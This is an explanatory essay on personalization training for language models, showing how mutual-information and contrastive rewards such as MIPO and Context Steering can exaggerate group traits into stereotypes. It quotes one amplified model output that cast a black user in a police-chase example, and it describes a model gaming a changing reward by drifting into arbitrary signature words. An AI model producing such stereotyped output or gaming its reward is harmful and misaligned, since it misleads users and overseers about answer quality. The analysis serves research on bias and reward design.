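# When rewarding distinctiveness across users exaggerates stereotypes and identity cues

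## How assistants adapt to users, and why some methods reward distinct answers

In work on language models, personalization means fitting an answer to the person who asked for it. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) imagine the request "Explain random variables" coming from someone with a PhD in mathematics and from a seventh-grader who has just learned about probability. The mathematician probably wants the formal definition, a measurable function from a probability space to the real numbers. The seventh-grader needs an example, such as a die with a number attached to each way it can land, and no measure theory. An answer halfway between the two would bore the mathematician and confuse the seventh-grader. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the depth, wording and examples should change.

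*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) classifies a request as non-personalizable if it has a single correct answer ("What is 2+2?") or asks for a translation, and as personalizable if its answers can differ meaningfully in content, tone, style or depth.

### Basic terms

The *user context*, written c, is whatever the model receives about a user, which may be a profile, a stated preference, past messages, or facts that a commercial assistant has stored from earlier chats. The *generic answer* is what the model writes to the same request without c. A profile doesn't determine what a user wants from a particular request, so *VIBE-Bench* (2026) separates the profile, which stays the same across all of a user's requests, from the preference that should guide the answer to one of them. For example, a mathematician preparing a lesson for a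 niece in seventh grade wants an answer at the niece's level.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to every whole answer. Training changes these probabilities, starting from a fixed *reference model* that usually follows instructions already. In *preference training*, people compare two answers to a request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward function r, a formula that scores each answer so that a larger gap between two scores means a higher chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, they adjust the model to write answers that score well.

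Without a brake, the model would drift toward whatever odd text the reward function happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the trained model's distribution of answers moves from the reference model's (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who defined the measure). The model maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model),

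where β sets the price of moving away. The best solution has a simple form, which Nam and colleagues also use: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). The reward multiplies odds that the reference model had already set.

Ordinary preference training scores an answer by how well it suits a request. A *distinctiveness reward* also favours answers that are likely for a given user but unlikely for other users, or unlikely when no user is specified.

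### Answering a person, playing one, and simulating many

Researchers put descriptions of people into prompts for three purposes. The first is to have the model answer a user who fits the description. The second is to have it answer as such a person, after a *persona prompt* like "You are a mathematician". The third is to have it fill in a questionnaire as hundreds of different people would, so that researchers can compare the totals with a real poll. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, divide the literature into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) makes this distinction in the wording of the prompt: "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a fireman". For survey simulations, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists a direct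 instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person one ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and a mock interview in which the respondent has already stated a gender.

Personas, simulated respondents and personalized answers all come from adding a description of a person to the request, which shifts the probabilities of possible answers. A persona or simulated respondent has to resemble the people it depicts, but an answer to a user has to help, and it can do that without resembling the user. A seventh-grader, for example, does not need an explanation written in the voice of a seventh-grader. Group traits are therefore appropriate when depicting a group, but a reply should reflect them only where they bear on what the person needs.

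Some evidence suggests that models also handle the two roles differently internally. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions fall back into the assistant's role even when they should be simulating the user. The paper defines a "user role" direction as the average difference in a model's internal activity when it interprets 720 dialogues from the user's side and from the assistant's side. Shifting the model's activity along that direction made its simulated users more faithful.

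A finding that models exaggerate group traits in role-play or simulated polls bears only indirectly on real assistants. It shows which associations between groups and traits a model can draw on, but whether the model does so when a member of the group asks for help has been studied less. *Position is Power* (2025) contrasts role-based prompts with audience-based ones ("The user is a concerned mother") and notes that the latter "remain understudied". Newer studies test the two separately. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) presents identities both as "You are a/n…" and as "I am a/n…", and treats the second as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to mirror a user's supposed beliefs. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the user's identity, the user's opinion and the model's persona across all eight combinations.

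### The case for distinctiveness

Advocates of rewarding distinct answers object that models answer everyone alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They measured how similar the answers were, on a scale with a maximum of 1, by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a single model's answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Nam and colleagues cite this work as a reason to train for personalization.

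It is unclear how much of that similarity comes from repeated ideas. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which already brings their embeddings close together. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also passed 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is hard to say how much variety is missing. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised diversity without new training.

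Stronger evidence for this complaint comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), in which Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in values, for instance secular against traditional. Then 21 models answered the same requests freely, and an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers, rated their answers on the same scales. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores. The comparison is a little uneven, since the people chose from prepared options while the models wrote their own answers, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain why all 21 models favored the same values.

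This also affects training. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would welcome words about their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If the model never offers the first kind, nobody can mark it as better, and the model cannot learn from preference training that anyone wants it. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy for this part of the problem. Asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%, so the models could already write such replies.

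AI agents that make choices for users can also reduce variety between people. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), agents picked Facebook pages for users. A generic agent's picks were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than a baseline drawn from the users' own likes. Giving the agent the user's profile cut that gap by more than half, to 0.08.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes a second argument, that a single reward function serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training will favour directness, and the 40% get a model that suits them badly. Training can also make the model's answers much more lopsided than the annotators' preferences. A shared reward fitted to that split scores direct answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.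 Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model writes both kinds equally often. The formula above then multiplies the odds of a direct answer by about 58, and the trained model gives one 98% of the time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes an even split, in which one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. The shared reward scores both answers about equally and satisfies neither user. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the unfairness to the objective itself, which gives a preference more influence the more often it appears in the data. The KL penalty does not help, because it keeps the trained model close to a reference model that, as *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement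 Learning* (2025) points out, tends to overfit to majority behaviour.

All this supports finding out what each user wants, but it does not yet give a reason to care how that user differs from everyone else. Gârbacea proposes personalization within shared safety limits, which a model could achieve by adapting to users individually, without comparing them.

### Modelling the differences between users

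Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring What Makes You Unique* that identifying what sets a user apart requires comparing their history with other users' histories. Comparing reviewers would show, for example, that thousands call an album "great" but few always discuss the quality of the vinyl pressing.

Their method, Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL), writes product reviews in the manner of a particular user. It proceeds as follows.

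1. DPL retrieves eight of the user's past reviews that are relevant to the new item.
2. For each one, it gathers other people's reviews of the same item and sorts them into five clusters of similar texts. It takes the most central reviewer from each of the four clusters to which the user does not belong. These four stand for the crowd.
3. A language model compares the user's review with those four along set dimensions: writing style (vocabulary and sentence structure), emotional style (how positive or negative), and semantic style (how dense and well ordered the content is).
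4. A language model condenses these comparisons, together with the user's own reviews, into a summary. The summary goes into the prompt for the new review.

The team tested DPL on Amazon reviews of films, music and books, and measured how closely each generated review matched the one the user had written. DPL scored highest on every measure, with an average gain of 4.29% over the best competing methods in the music category. Comparing users improves results much less than having any information about the user in the first place. On books, a standard word-overlap score was 0.271 with no user information, 0.324 with plain retrieval of past reviews, and 0.332 with DPL.

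When Qiu and colleagues chose the least similar reviewers for comparison, to maximize the contrast, DPL did slightly worse, and about as well as with reviewers picked at random. When they removed the set dimensions and let the model look for any difference, the word-overlap score fell back to the level of plain retrieval. They also report larger gains for "unique" users, those whose writing is far from the average. But these gains are relative to an assistant with no user information, and almost any use of a person's history should help most when the person is unusual.

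*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of two successors that change how the comparison works, compares users through arithmetic on embeddings instead of in words. Its method subtracts the embeddings of other people's reviews from the embedding of the user's own review, averages the results, compresses them and feeds them to the model alongside the user's history. The reported gains over the strongest competitor are 5.05% on one measure of overlap, 4.21% on another, METEOR, and 82.59% on BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. Here too, the user's history accounts for most of the performance. On books, the METEOR score was 0.311 with the user's own embedding and past texts, and 0.316 after the differences were added.

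In *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model chooses its own dimensions of difference between users and explains them. A separate check then discards differences that look spurious. The method's best BLEU gain over DPL on books is 23.0%, but with a comparison model more than twice the size of DPL's. At equal size, the gain is about 11%.

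In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test of what is personal. A user's past record can improve an answer just by being a good example, whoever wrote it, so they replace it with a matched record from another user and check whether the original helps more. Being specific to the user counts only if the whole profile produces better answers than no profile.

DPL and its successors use differences as information, then check the output against something the user wrote. Other methods put the comparison into the objective. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, still train on users' real texts, but give extra weight to words that the user's information makes likelier. They report an average improvement of over 10%, and up to 68.04%, on a benchmark of personalized writing. *Personalized LLM Decoding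 via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) favours, as the model writes its answer, words that are likelier under a model tuned to the user than under the base model. *PrLM* (2025) trains a reward model on 5,000 pairs to prefer answers written with a user's profile over those written without one. The reward model sees the request and the answer, but not the profile. Mutual Information Preference Optimization, the method for which Nam and colleagues devised the random-variables example, trains on similar pairs without human labels.

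Such objectives reward an answer for being distinct without measuring whether the features that make it distinct are useful. Suppose the seventh-grader's explanation of a random variable adds a skateboard and two jokes about homework. These are more likely in an answer for a seventh-grader than in one for a mathematician, so they can raise the score, as the die does, even if they don't help anyone understand the concept. When c contains an *identity cue*, a signal of group membership such as a name, a dialect or a religion, the easiest way to make the answer distinct may be to display the group's best-known traits, which may push it toward caricature. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in the ethics statement for their embedding method, writing that modelling differences between users may "amplify existing biases". Their experiments used generated reviews, which can be compared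 with the ones users wrote. They could not have settled whether the problem arises in explanations, because a user who asks for an explanation has not written one to compare with the answer.

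## How a mutual-information reward enlarges small differences

Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), which Nam and colleagues proposed, is a convenient distinctiveness reward to study because a single formula defines it. From that formula, one can work out by hand which answers a fully trained model would give and how training would change a small difference between two groups of users.

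### What mutual information measures

*Mutual information* is how much knowing the answer tells you about the user context, averaged over users. It is also how much the context tells you about the answer, since the two amounts are always equal. For a request x, a context c and an answer y, it is

average of log [ p(y|x,c) / p(y|x) ].

The top of the fraction is the probability that the model gives this answer to this user. The bottom is the probability that it gives the same answer to a user picked at random. If the model answers everyone alike, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is highest when the user can be identified from every answer.

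In an invented example, users belong to two equal-sized groups, A and B, and all ask the same question. The model puts a sports analogy into 30% of its answers to group A and 10% of its answers to group B, and the answers differ in no other way. An observer who guesses A when an answer contains an analogy and B otherwise is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. The mutual information between group and answer is about 0.05 bits, while 1 bit would identify the group with certainty.

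The log ratio also gives each individual answer a score. For a user in group A, an answer with the analogy scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 in natural logarithms, and an answer without it scores −0.13. In group B the scores are −0.69 with the analogy and 0.12 without. A reward equal to this log ratio therefore favours analogies for everyone in A and discourages them for everyone in B, even though most answers to both groups lack one.

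### How MIPO builds its training pairs

MIPO makes its preference pairs automatically, as follows.

1. The reference model answers the request with the user's context in the prompt. This becomes the "chosen" answer.
2. The same model answers the same request again, either with no context (a *missing* context) or with another user's context, picked at random. This becomes the "rejected" answer.
3. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from such pairs without first fitting a separate reward function, makes the chosen answer likelier relative to the rejected one.

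Nobody checks that the chosen answer is better. The two answers differ only in where they came from, so the pairs can teach the model only what separates an answer written for this user from one written for someone else or for no one in particular. Nam and colleagues show that the reward implied by such pairs is

r(x,y,c) = log [ p(y|x,c) / p(y|x) ],

with both probabilities taken from the fixed reference model. This is the quantity whose average is the mutual information.

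In the example, each pair for a user from group A has a chosen answer with a 30% chance of containing an analogy and a rejected answer with the overall 20% chance. Only the chosen answer has an analogy in 24% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has one in 14%. In the remaining pairs, both answers have one or neither does. So 63% of the pairs that differ favour the analogy, although the model left it out of 70% of its answers to group A.

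The choice of rejected answer matters because a language model's generic answer need not equal the average of its answers to all users. Nam and colleagues treat the two as equal, which would make both kinds of rejected answer estimates of the same thing. Suppose that every answer with a context begins by acknowledging the user's preferences, and no generic answer does. That opening earns a large reward with missing contexts, even though it doesn't distinguish between users, and no reward with random contexts. In general, the average reward against generic answers is the mutual information plus the KL distance from the average personalized answer to the generic one.

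This may account for some of the results. In most of the comparisons, training with missing contexts worked at least as well as training with random ones. On one data set, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 75% of the time after training with missing contexts and 56% with random ones. MIPO may partly be training models to attend more to whatever is in the context.

### What the training achieved

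Nam and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each with the same model before training, giving both versions the user's context in the prompt. Two of their data sets contain choices by real users. Community Alignment comes from the study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, and PRISM holds conversations by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A larger model judged how well each answer suited the user's context, and an answer succeeded if it scored at least as high as the one the user had picked. The third data set, Multifaceted Bench, has synthetic preferences, and GPT-4o wrote the answer to match.

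On average across the data sets, MIPO raised the success rate in relative terms by 3% to 16% for four of the models and by 51% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The small Qwen's rate rose from 47% to 71%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's rose from 69% to 71%. The published scores use whichever kind of rejected answer did best in each case, which slightly inflates the method's results. The team also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Four judge models from OpenAI and Google chose its answers over the untrained model's in 54% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

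MIPO also made answers more varied. Nam and colleagues measured this with self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's answers share fewer short runs of words. The average score fell for all five models, from 0.310 to 0.256 for the small Qwen but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for the largest. The score rose slightly in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and data set. Nam and colleagues present the lower averages as evidence that personalization can counter the sameness of model output.

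The judge's instructions gave 1 point to a "general" answer and 5 to one that addressed the user's preference. The score therefore partly measures the same thing as the reward, and it would not detect an answer that overemphasized the preference. In an example from the paper's appendix, a user says they like answers about food to consider dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health. They then ask why a speaker in a dialogue, who is "longing for a nice salad", decides to join a colleague for lunch. After MIPO, a Llama model lists four possible reasons, and the first three are headed "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters". Under the second, it suggests that the speaker may have a cultural preference for salads. The fourth reason, that the speaker would like some company, is the most plausible. The answer still improves on the default one, which misread the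 question, but most of its outline comes from the user's description of themselves.

### What full training would do to a 30% and a 10%

As explained above, with a KL penalty of weight β the best new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). In MIPO the old probability is p(y|x,c), because the reference model already sees the context. The reward is a logarithm, so the exponential turns it back into a ratio, and the optimum is

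p\*(y|x,c) ∝ p(y|x,c) · [ p(y|x,c) / p(y|x) ]^(1/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The exponent 1/β is the *steering strength*, λ. It says how far the answer goes beyond the model's ordinary response to the context.

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Each group's log-odds move away from the overall log-odds by λ times the gap between them. The analogy starts at log-odds of −0.85 in group A, −2.20 in group B and −1.39 overall, so group A is 0.54 above the overall value and group B is 0.81 below it. With λ = 3, group A moves to −0.85 + 3 × 0.54 = 0.77, a probability of 68%. Group B moves to −2.20 − 3 × 0.81 = −4.63, a probability of about 1%.

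| Steering strength λ | KL weight β | Analogies, group A | Analogies, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (context ignored) | – | 20% | 20% |
| 0 (ordinary prompting) | – | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 42% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 68% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.003% |

Suppose the starting figures were right, so that 30% of the people in group A and 10% of those in group B want an analogy. At λ = 3, the model gives group A more than twice as many analogies as its members want and gives group B almost none. An observer who guesses the group from the answer is now right 84% of the time instead of 60%. Mutual information has gone up about ninefold, but the answers fit both groups worse.

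The KL penalty limits how far the gap widens, but the gap still widens under any finite penalty because λ stays above zero. When λ is high, the variety within each group also almost disappears. At λ = 10, nearly everyone in A gets an analogy and almost no one in B does. A measure like self-BLEU, calculated across all users, could still show a gain in diversity if the two groups' answers had become different enough.

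The push also depends on the size of the group. Suppose group A makes up only a tenth of users. The overall rate of analogies is then 12%, much closer to group B's rate. At λ = 3, group A rises from 30% to 93%, while group B falls from 10% to 6%. Group B moves less because the majority largely determines the average. Using generic answers as the baseline can have the same effect when they resemble what the majority would get. For instance, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found generic answers almost entirely secular, so any religious content in an answer to a religious user would be far from the baseline.

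The calculation assumes that answers differ only in their analogy. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and a model can only write one answer at a time, so including one feature can mean leaving out another. The formula still applies to whole answers, and those with the highest ratio gain the most, whichever features produce it.

### The same formula without training

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, reached this formula by another route. Their method leaves the model unchanged and intervenes as it writes. For each next word, the model computes one set of scores with the user's context and one without it. The method then combines them:

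(1 + λ) × score with context − λ × score without context.

The scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so each word's new probability is proportional to p(word|x,c) · [ p(word|x,c) / p(word|x) ]^λ. This is MIPO's optimum with λ = 1/β. (A later formula in the same paper starts from the context-free probability, and its exponent is one higher for the same output.)

Context Steering matches the optimum for MIPO only approximately, because it rescales the probabilities at every word, whereas the optimum rescales them once, over whole answers. Full training would therefore also favour a bland opening word that tends to lead to a distinctive continuation, but Context Steering would not. As a result, the trained optimum can enlarge differences more than Context Steering does at the same λ.

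Still, Context Steering (He et al.) gives a rough idea of what strong amplification looks like. In one example, Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, is asked to explain Newton's second law to someone who says "I am a toddler". Without that context, the model compares two cars of different mass. With ordinary prompting, it talks about pushing a toy car. When the context's influence is amplified (λ = 1), the reply includes a shout of "WOWZA!", giggling and pretending to bounce the child up and down, with one sentence in between about pushing hard to go faster. The amplification mostly made the model act more like someone who talks to toddlers.

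The appendix has a more troubling example, in which the same request comes from "a white person interested in science" or "a black person interested in science". With ordinary prompting, both users get a standard explanation of the law. At λ = 1, the model writes that the black user has every right to be proud of their heritage. At λ = 3, it uses the example of pushing a toy car for the white user, after some remarks about not defining people by race. For the black user, it uses the example of walking down the street while a police officer runs to stop them, and calculates the force from the officer's mass and acceleration.

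He and colleagues include this example to show how steering can expose a bias that the model already has, which fits the formula. The police officer must have been somewhat more likely for the black user from the start, though perhaps still far too unlikely to appear in an ordinary answer. But the team picked this single pair of answers from an old model to illustrate a point, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

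The paper's systematic bias experiments amplify a statement about equality rather than the user's identity, so they don't answer that question either. He and colleagues added a sentence such as "All people should be treated equally regardless of age" and steered toward it. They used the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", stronger steering generally raised accuracy and reduced bias in most subjects. On questions that contained the needed information, accuracy fell. He and colleagues suggest that the sentence about equality obscured the relevant facts. In a second test, in which a model had to link words with social groups, steering toward equality made Llama-2-7b-chat refuse more often. To learn what happens when the amplified context is the user's own race or religion, one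 would have to steer on that over many requests.

In another test, He and colleagues had the model paraphrase a tweet in the style of a person whose earlier tweets served as context, then measured word overlap with what that person had written. Overlap was 0.39 with ordinary prompting and 0.36 at λ = 0.2. It was highest, at 0.42, when λ = −0.5, which gave the context less influence than usual, and it was 0.40 when the model ignored the context entirely. He and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant tweets in the context. In their user study, however, people rated answers as more personalized as λ increased.

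### Keeping amplified text readable

Strong steering eventually ruins the text. He and colleagues advise keeping λ between −4 and 4, and at λ = 6 their model produced strings of words run together. This happens because the formula can favor a very unlikely word if the context greatly raises its probability. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1% with the context and 0.001% without it. The ratio is 100, so at λ = 3 the word's weight is 0.001 × 100³ = 1,000. A sensible word with probabilities of 50% and 40% has a weight of about 1, so the model is about 1,000 times as likely to choose the unlikely word.

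The decoding method in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, called CoPe, includes a guard against this. CoPe compares a model tuned on one user's texts with a base model tuned only on the task. At each step it discards every word whose probability under the user's model is less than a tenth of the likeliest word's. Among those that remain, it picks the word with the highest value of

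log p(user's model) − α × log p(base model).

CoPe always picks the top-scoring word, so only the ranking of words matters, and Context Steering gives the same ranking when λ = α/(1 − α). CoPe sets α to 0.3 for short texts such as headlines and 0.1 for longer ones such as reviews, which corresponds to λ of about 0.43 and 0.11. Both values are far weaker than the strengths at which Context Steering produced its strangest answers. If a model sampled its answers at λ = 0.43, the 30% and 10% in the invented example would become 35% and 7%.

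At these strengths, the contrast brought the output slightly closer to what users had written. For scientific abstracts, a standard overlap score rose from 0.218 with a model tuned on the user's texts to 0.232 with the contrast added, and to 0.239 with an extra round of preference training. For headlines, it rose only from 0.181 to 0.184. Performance on headlines peaked at α = 0.3 and declined slightly at higher values. A small amount of contrast can therefore correct for a model that underuses information about a user, and comparing the output with the user's real texts shows when adding more stops helping.

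The cutoff prevents nonsense but not exaggeration, because a stereotyped phrase that is fairly common in answers to a group passes easily, as the sports analogy would at 30%.

### When the reward changes along with the model

MIPO's reward compares probabilities under the fixed reference model. Several other methods instead measure mutual information on the model being trained. This choice affects which kind of distinctiveness the method rewards.

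Suppose the reference model begins 5% of its answers to each group with the word "Indeed". Under MIPO the ratio is 1, so the reward is zero throughout training. Under the alternative, chance might shift the rates to 6% for group A and 4% for group B. "Indeed" then earns a small reward in group A, training makes it more common there, and the reward grows. Eventually "Indeed" could begin every answer to group A and none to group B, so an observer could identify the group perfectly from a word that has nothing to do with either. The same can happen with any recognizable signature, including one that first appears during training.

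A fixed reward rules out such arbitrary codes because it can only amplify differences that the reference model already makes between users. These include any associations between groups and traits that the model learned from its training text, so the reward can amplify the model's stereotypes too.

Methods that measure mutual information during training usually estimate it with a contrast called InfoNCE. It takes an answer and N contexts, one of which produced the answer, and computes

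log [ p(answer | right context) / average of p(answer | each of the N contexts) ].

The average in the denominator includes the right context, so it is at least 1/N of the numerator. The fraction therefore cannot exceed N, and the estimate cannot exceed log N. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) states this limit for the general case. In the simulations of *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), the estimate levelled off while the true mutual information kept growing. With two contexts, the limit is log 2, about 0.69. Once an answer fits its own context and is practically impossible under the other, making it more distinctive brings no further reward. This limits the reward for a signature, but the model may need quite a blatant one to reach the limit. MIPO's reward for a single answer has no such limit, because the ratio of two probabilities can be arbitrarily large.

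*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of contrast to written principles instead of users. In its method, SAMI, one model writes principles and their opposites, such as "summaries should be concise" and "summaries should be long-winded". A second model answers requests under different sets of principles. Training then increases the mutual information between principles and answers. It compares different principles for the same answer, and different answers for the same principles.

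After three rounds of training, judges preferred the Mistral model to the original in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on potentially harmful ones. Fränken and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on more colourful principles, such as "talk like a pirate". With a principle like that, the user is asking for a broad display of the best-known traits, which is also what the objective rewards.

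SAMI relies on stopping early. Fränken and colleagues report that training for too long makes the model write "gibberish". A KL penalty did not help in their initial tests, so they kept the number of training steps very small instead. Each round restarts from the original model, and the last round takes six steps for the Mistral model.

Nam and colleagues adapted InfoNCE and SAMI to personalization and compared them with MIPO. They also tried the most direct version, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method, to maximize the log ratio under the current model. The following table shows the methods' success rates, averaged over the three data sets.

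| Model | Prompting only | PPO, current model | InfoNCE | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 77% | 79% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3B | 79% | 79% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47% | 36% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen 3B | 63% | 63% | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 69% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Using PPO to reward mutual information, measured on the model in training, did almost nothing for four models and harmed the fifth. Nam and colleagues take this as support for the fixed reward, which they consider harder to game. The evidence is suggestive, but PPO and MIPO differ in training algorithm as well as reward. SAMI also measures mutual information on the model in training, and it came close to MIPO for four of the five models. With a judge's score added to the PPO reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reached 76%, better than with any method in the table. The data also seem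 to contain an error, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen have identical PPO results on Community Alignment, including the spread between runs.

### Why MIPO may exaggerate less than its formula

Nam and colleagues report no test of bias in the main paper or its appendices. Still, there are reasons to think the models they trained are less prone to exaggeration than the formula implies.

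The training stopped well short of the optimum. The paper's main equation gives the KL penalty a weight of 1, or λ = 1, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 for the actual runs. The ideal solution therefore has λ = 10, where the invented example ends at 99% and 0.003%. However, the learning rate was only one ten-millionth, and most models went through the data once. The small changes in self-BLEU also suggest a modest shift. So does the fluent text, since Context Steering breaks down well before λ = 10. Nam and colleagues don't report how far the trained models moved from the reference model, so the strength they reached is unknown. A developer who trained longer or with a higher learning rate would get closer to the optimum, and could not tell from the objective that the answers had gone too far.

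The contexts also differ from the groups in the example, and none was designed to be a demographic label. For the two data sets with real users, GPT-4o inferred general preferences, such as a warm tone or vivid description, from the answers a person had picked. For Multifaceted Bench, the contexts were first-person statements about style, background knowledge and similar matters.

A stated preference is close to an instruction. If someone says that they like short answers, the right share of short answers for that person is near 100%. A model that gives them 30% of the time gives too few, so raising the figure to 68% or 99% is an improvement. A group label only makes a preference more or less likely. If 30% of a group want short answers and nothing else is known about the person, 30% is the right rate, and raising it is an error. MIPO's good results with stated preferences therefore don't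 show that the same training would be safe with names, nationalities or religions in the context. The reward can't distinguish a stated preference from a group label, because it scores both by a ratio of probabilities.

Preferences can also be hard to separate from identity. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes a small experiment in which GPT-5.1 received a demographic profile along with statements of values from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The paper reports that adding the values raised homogenization from 81.4% to 93.3%, although they might be expected to make people more distinguishable as individuals. It suggests that the values worked as "demographic fingerprints". Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping. The experiment was preliminary and involved no distinctiveness reward, but it suggests that a list of inferred preferences can convey a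 user's group identity to the model without naming it.

### Using mutual information to choose the context

How much harm amplification can do depends on what the context contains, and mutual information can help to decide that as well. Fisher, Neville and Park (2026), in *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization*, use it to pick which stored facts about a user should go into the prompt. Their method, RUMS, measures how uncertain the model is about its answer, first without any facts and then with a given set of them. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is high when many answers are about equally likely. The value of a set of facts is

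entropy without the facts − entropy with the facts.

A model given no facts about the user spreads its probability over many restaurants when asked "Where should I eat lunch?" Adding the fact that the user lives in Austin, Texas, narrows the choice a great deal. If no set of facts lowers the entropy by more than a threshold, RUMS selects none, which is the right result for a trivia question. Computing these reductions for every request would be slow, so Fisher and colleagues compute them in advance for sample requests and train a small model to predict which facts RUMS would select.

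RUMS is safer than MIPO in that it selects what goes into the context and then lets the model respond as usual, at λ = 0. Fisher and colleagues found that its selections matched people's choices better than existing methods' selections did, including those of models 400 times as large.

The method treats certainty as a benefit. Fisher and colleagues prove that lower entropy means a more useful answer, assuming that the user has an ideal answer in mind and that the stored facts matter mainly because they reveal it. They add that this holds in practice only if the model's probabilities agree with human judgments. A stereotype can violate that condition by making the model more certain about what a person wants without making it right.

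In the invented example, the model's entropy about the analogy is 0.72 bits without the group label. Adding the label lowers it to 0.47 for users in group B but raises it to 0.88 for users in group A, because group A's 30% is closer to an even chance. RUMS might therefore keep the label for users in B and drop it for users in A, although it is equally accurate for both. The 50 kinds of facts in the experiments included age, location and name. A name is often a clue to a person's gender or ethnic background, and RUMS would keep it whenever it lowered the model's entropy enough.

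## Real difference, stereotype and caricature

A model that gives more sports analogies to one group of users than to another may be serving both groups well. But the difference may also come from a false belief about the group, or grow until the analogies displace the answers. Judging the difference requires distinguishing facts about a group, beliefs about it, and how a text depicts one of its members.

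A *real average difference* exists when a trait is more common, or stronger on average, in one group than in another. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues report in *Stereotypes* (2016) that men averaged 531 points out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, in 2013, while women averaged 499. The scores overlap so much that a person's sex is a poor predictor of their score.

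A *stereotype* ties a trait to the group itself, as in "women are bad at math". Some stereotypes are roughly accurate ("the Dutch are tall"). Others contain some truth but mislead, such as "the Irish have red hair". Only about 10% of Irish people do, though that is more than in most other groups. Flattering stereotypes are no more informative about an individual than unflattering ones. An Asian pupil who is struggling with fractions may get less help because of the stereotype that "Asians are good at math".

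A false stereotype has no real difference behind it. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked 300 Americans what they saw in abstract paintings and inkblots. A language model classified them as Republicans or Democrats from their words with 49% accuracy, no better than chance. Other participants predicted what Republicans and Democrats would see. The model could identify the party from those predictions 65% of the time, so people expected a difference that was barely there, if it existed at all.

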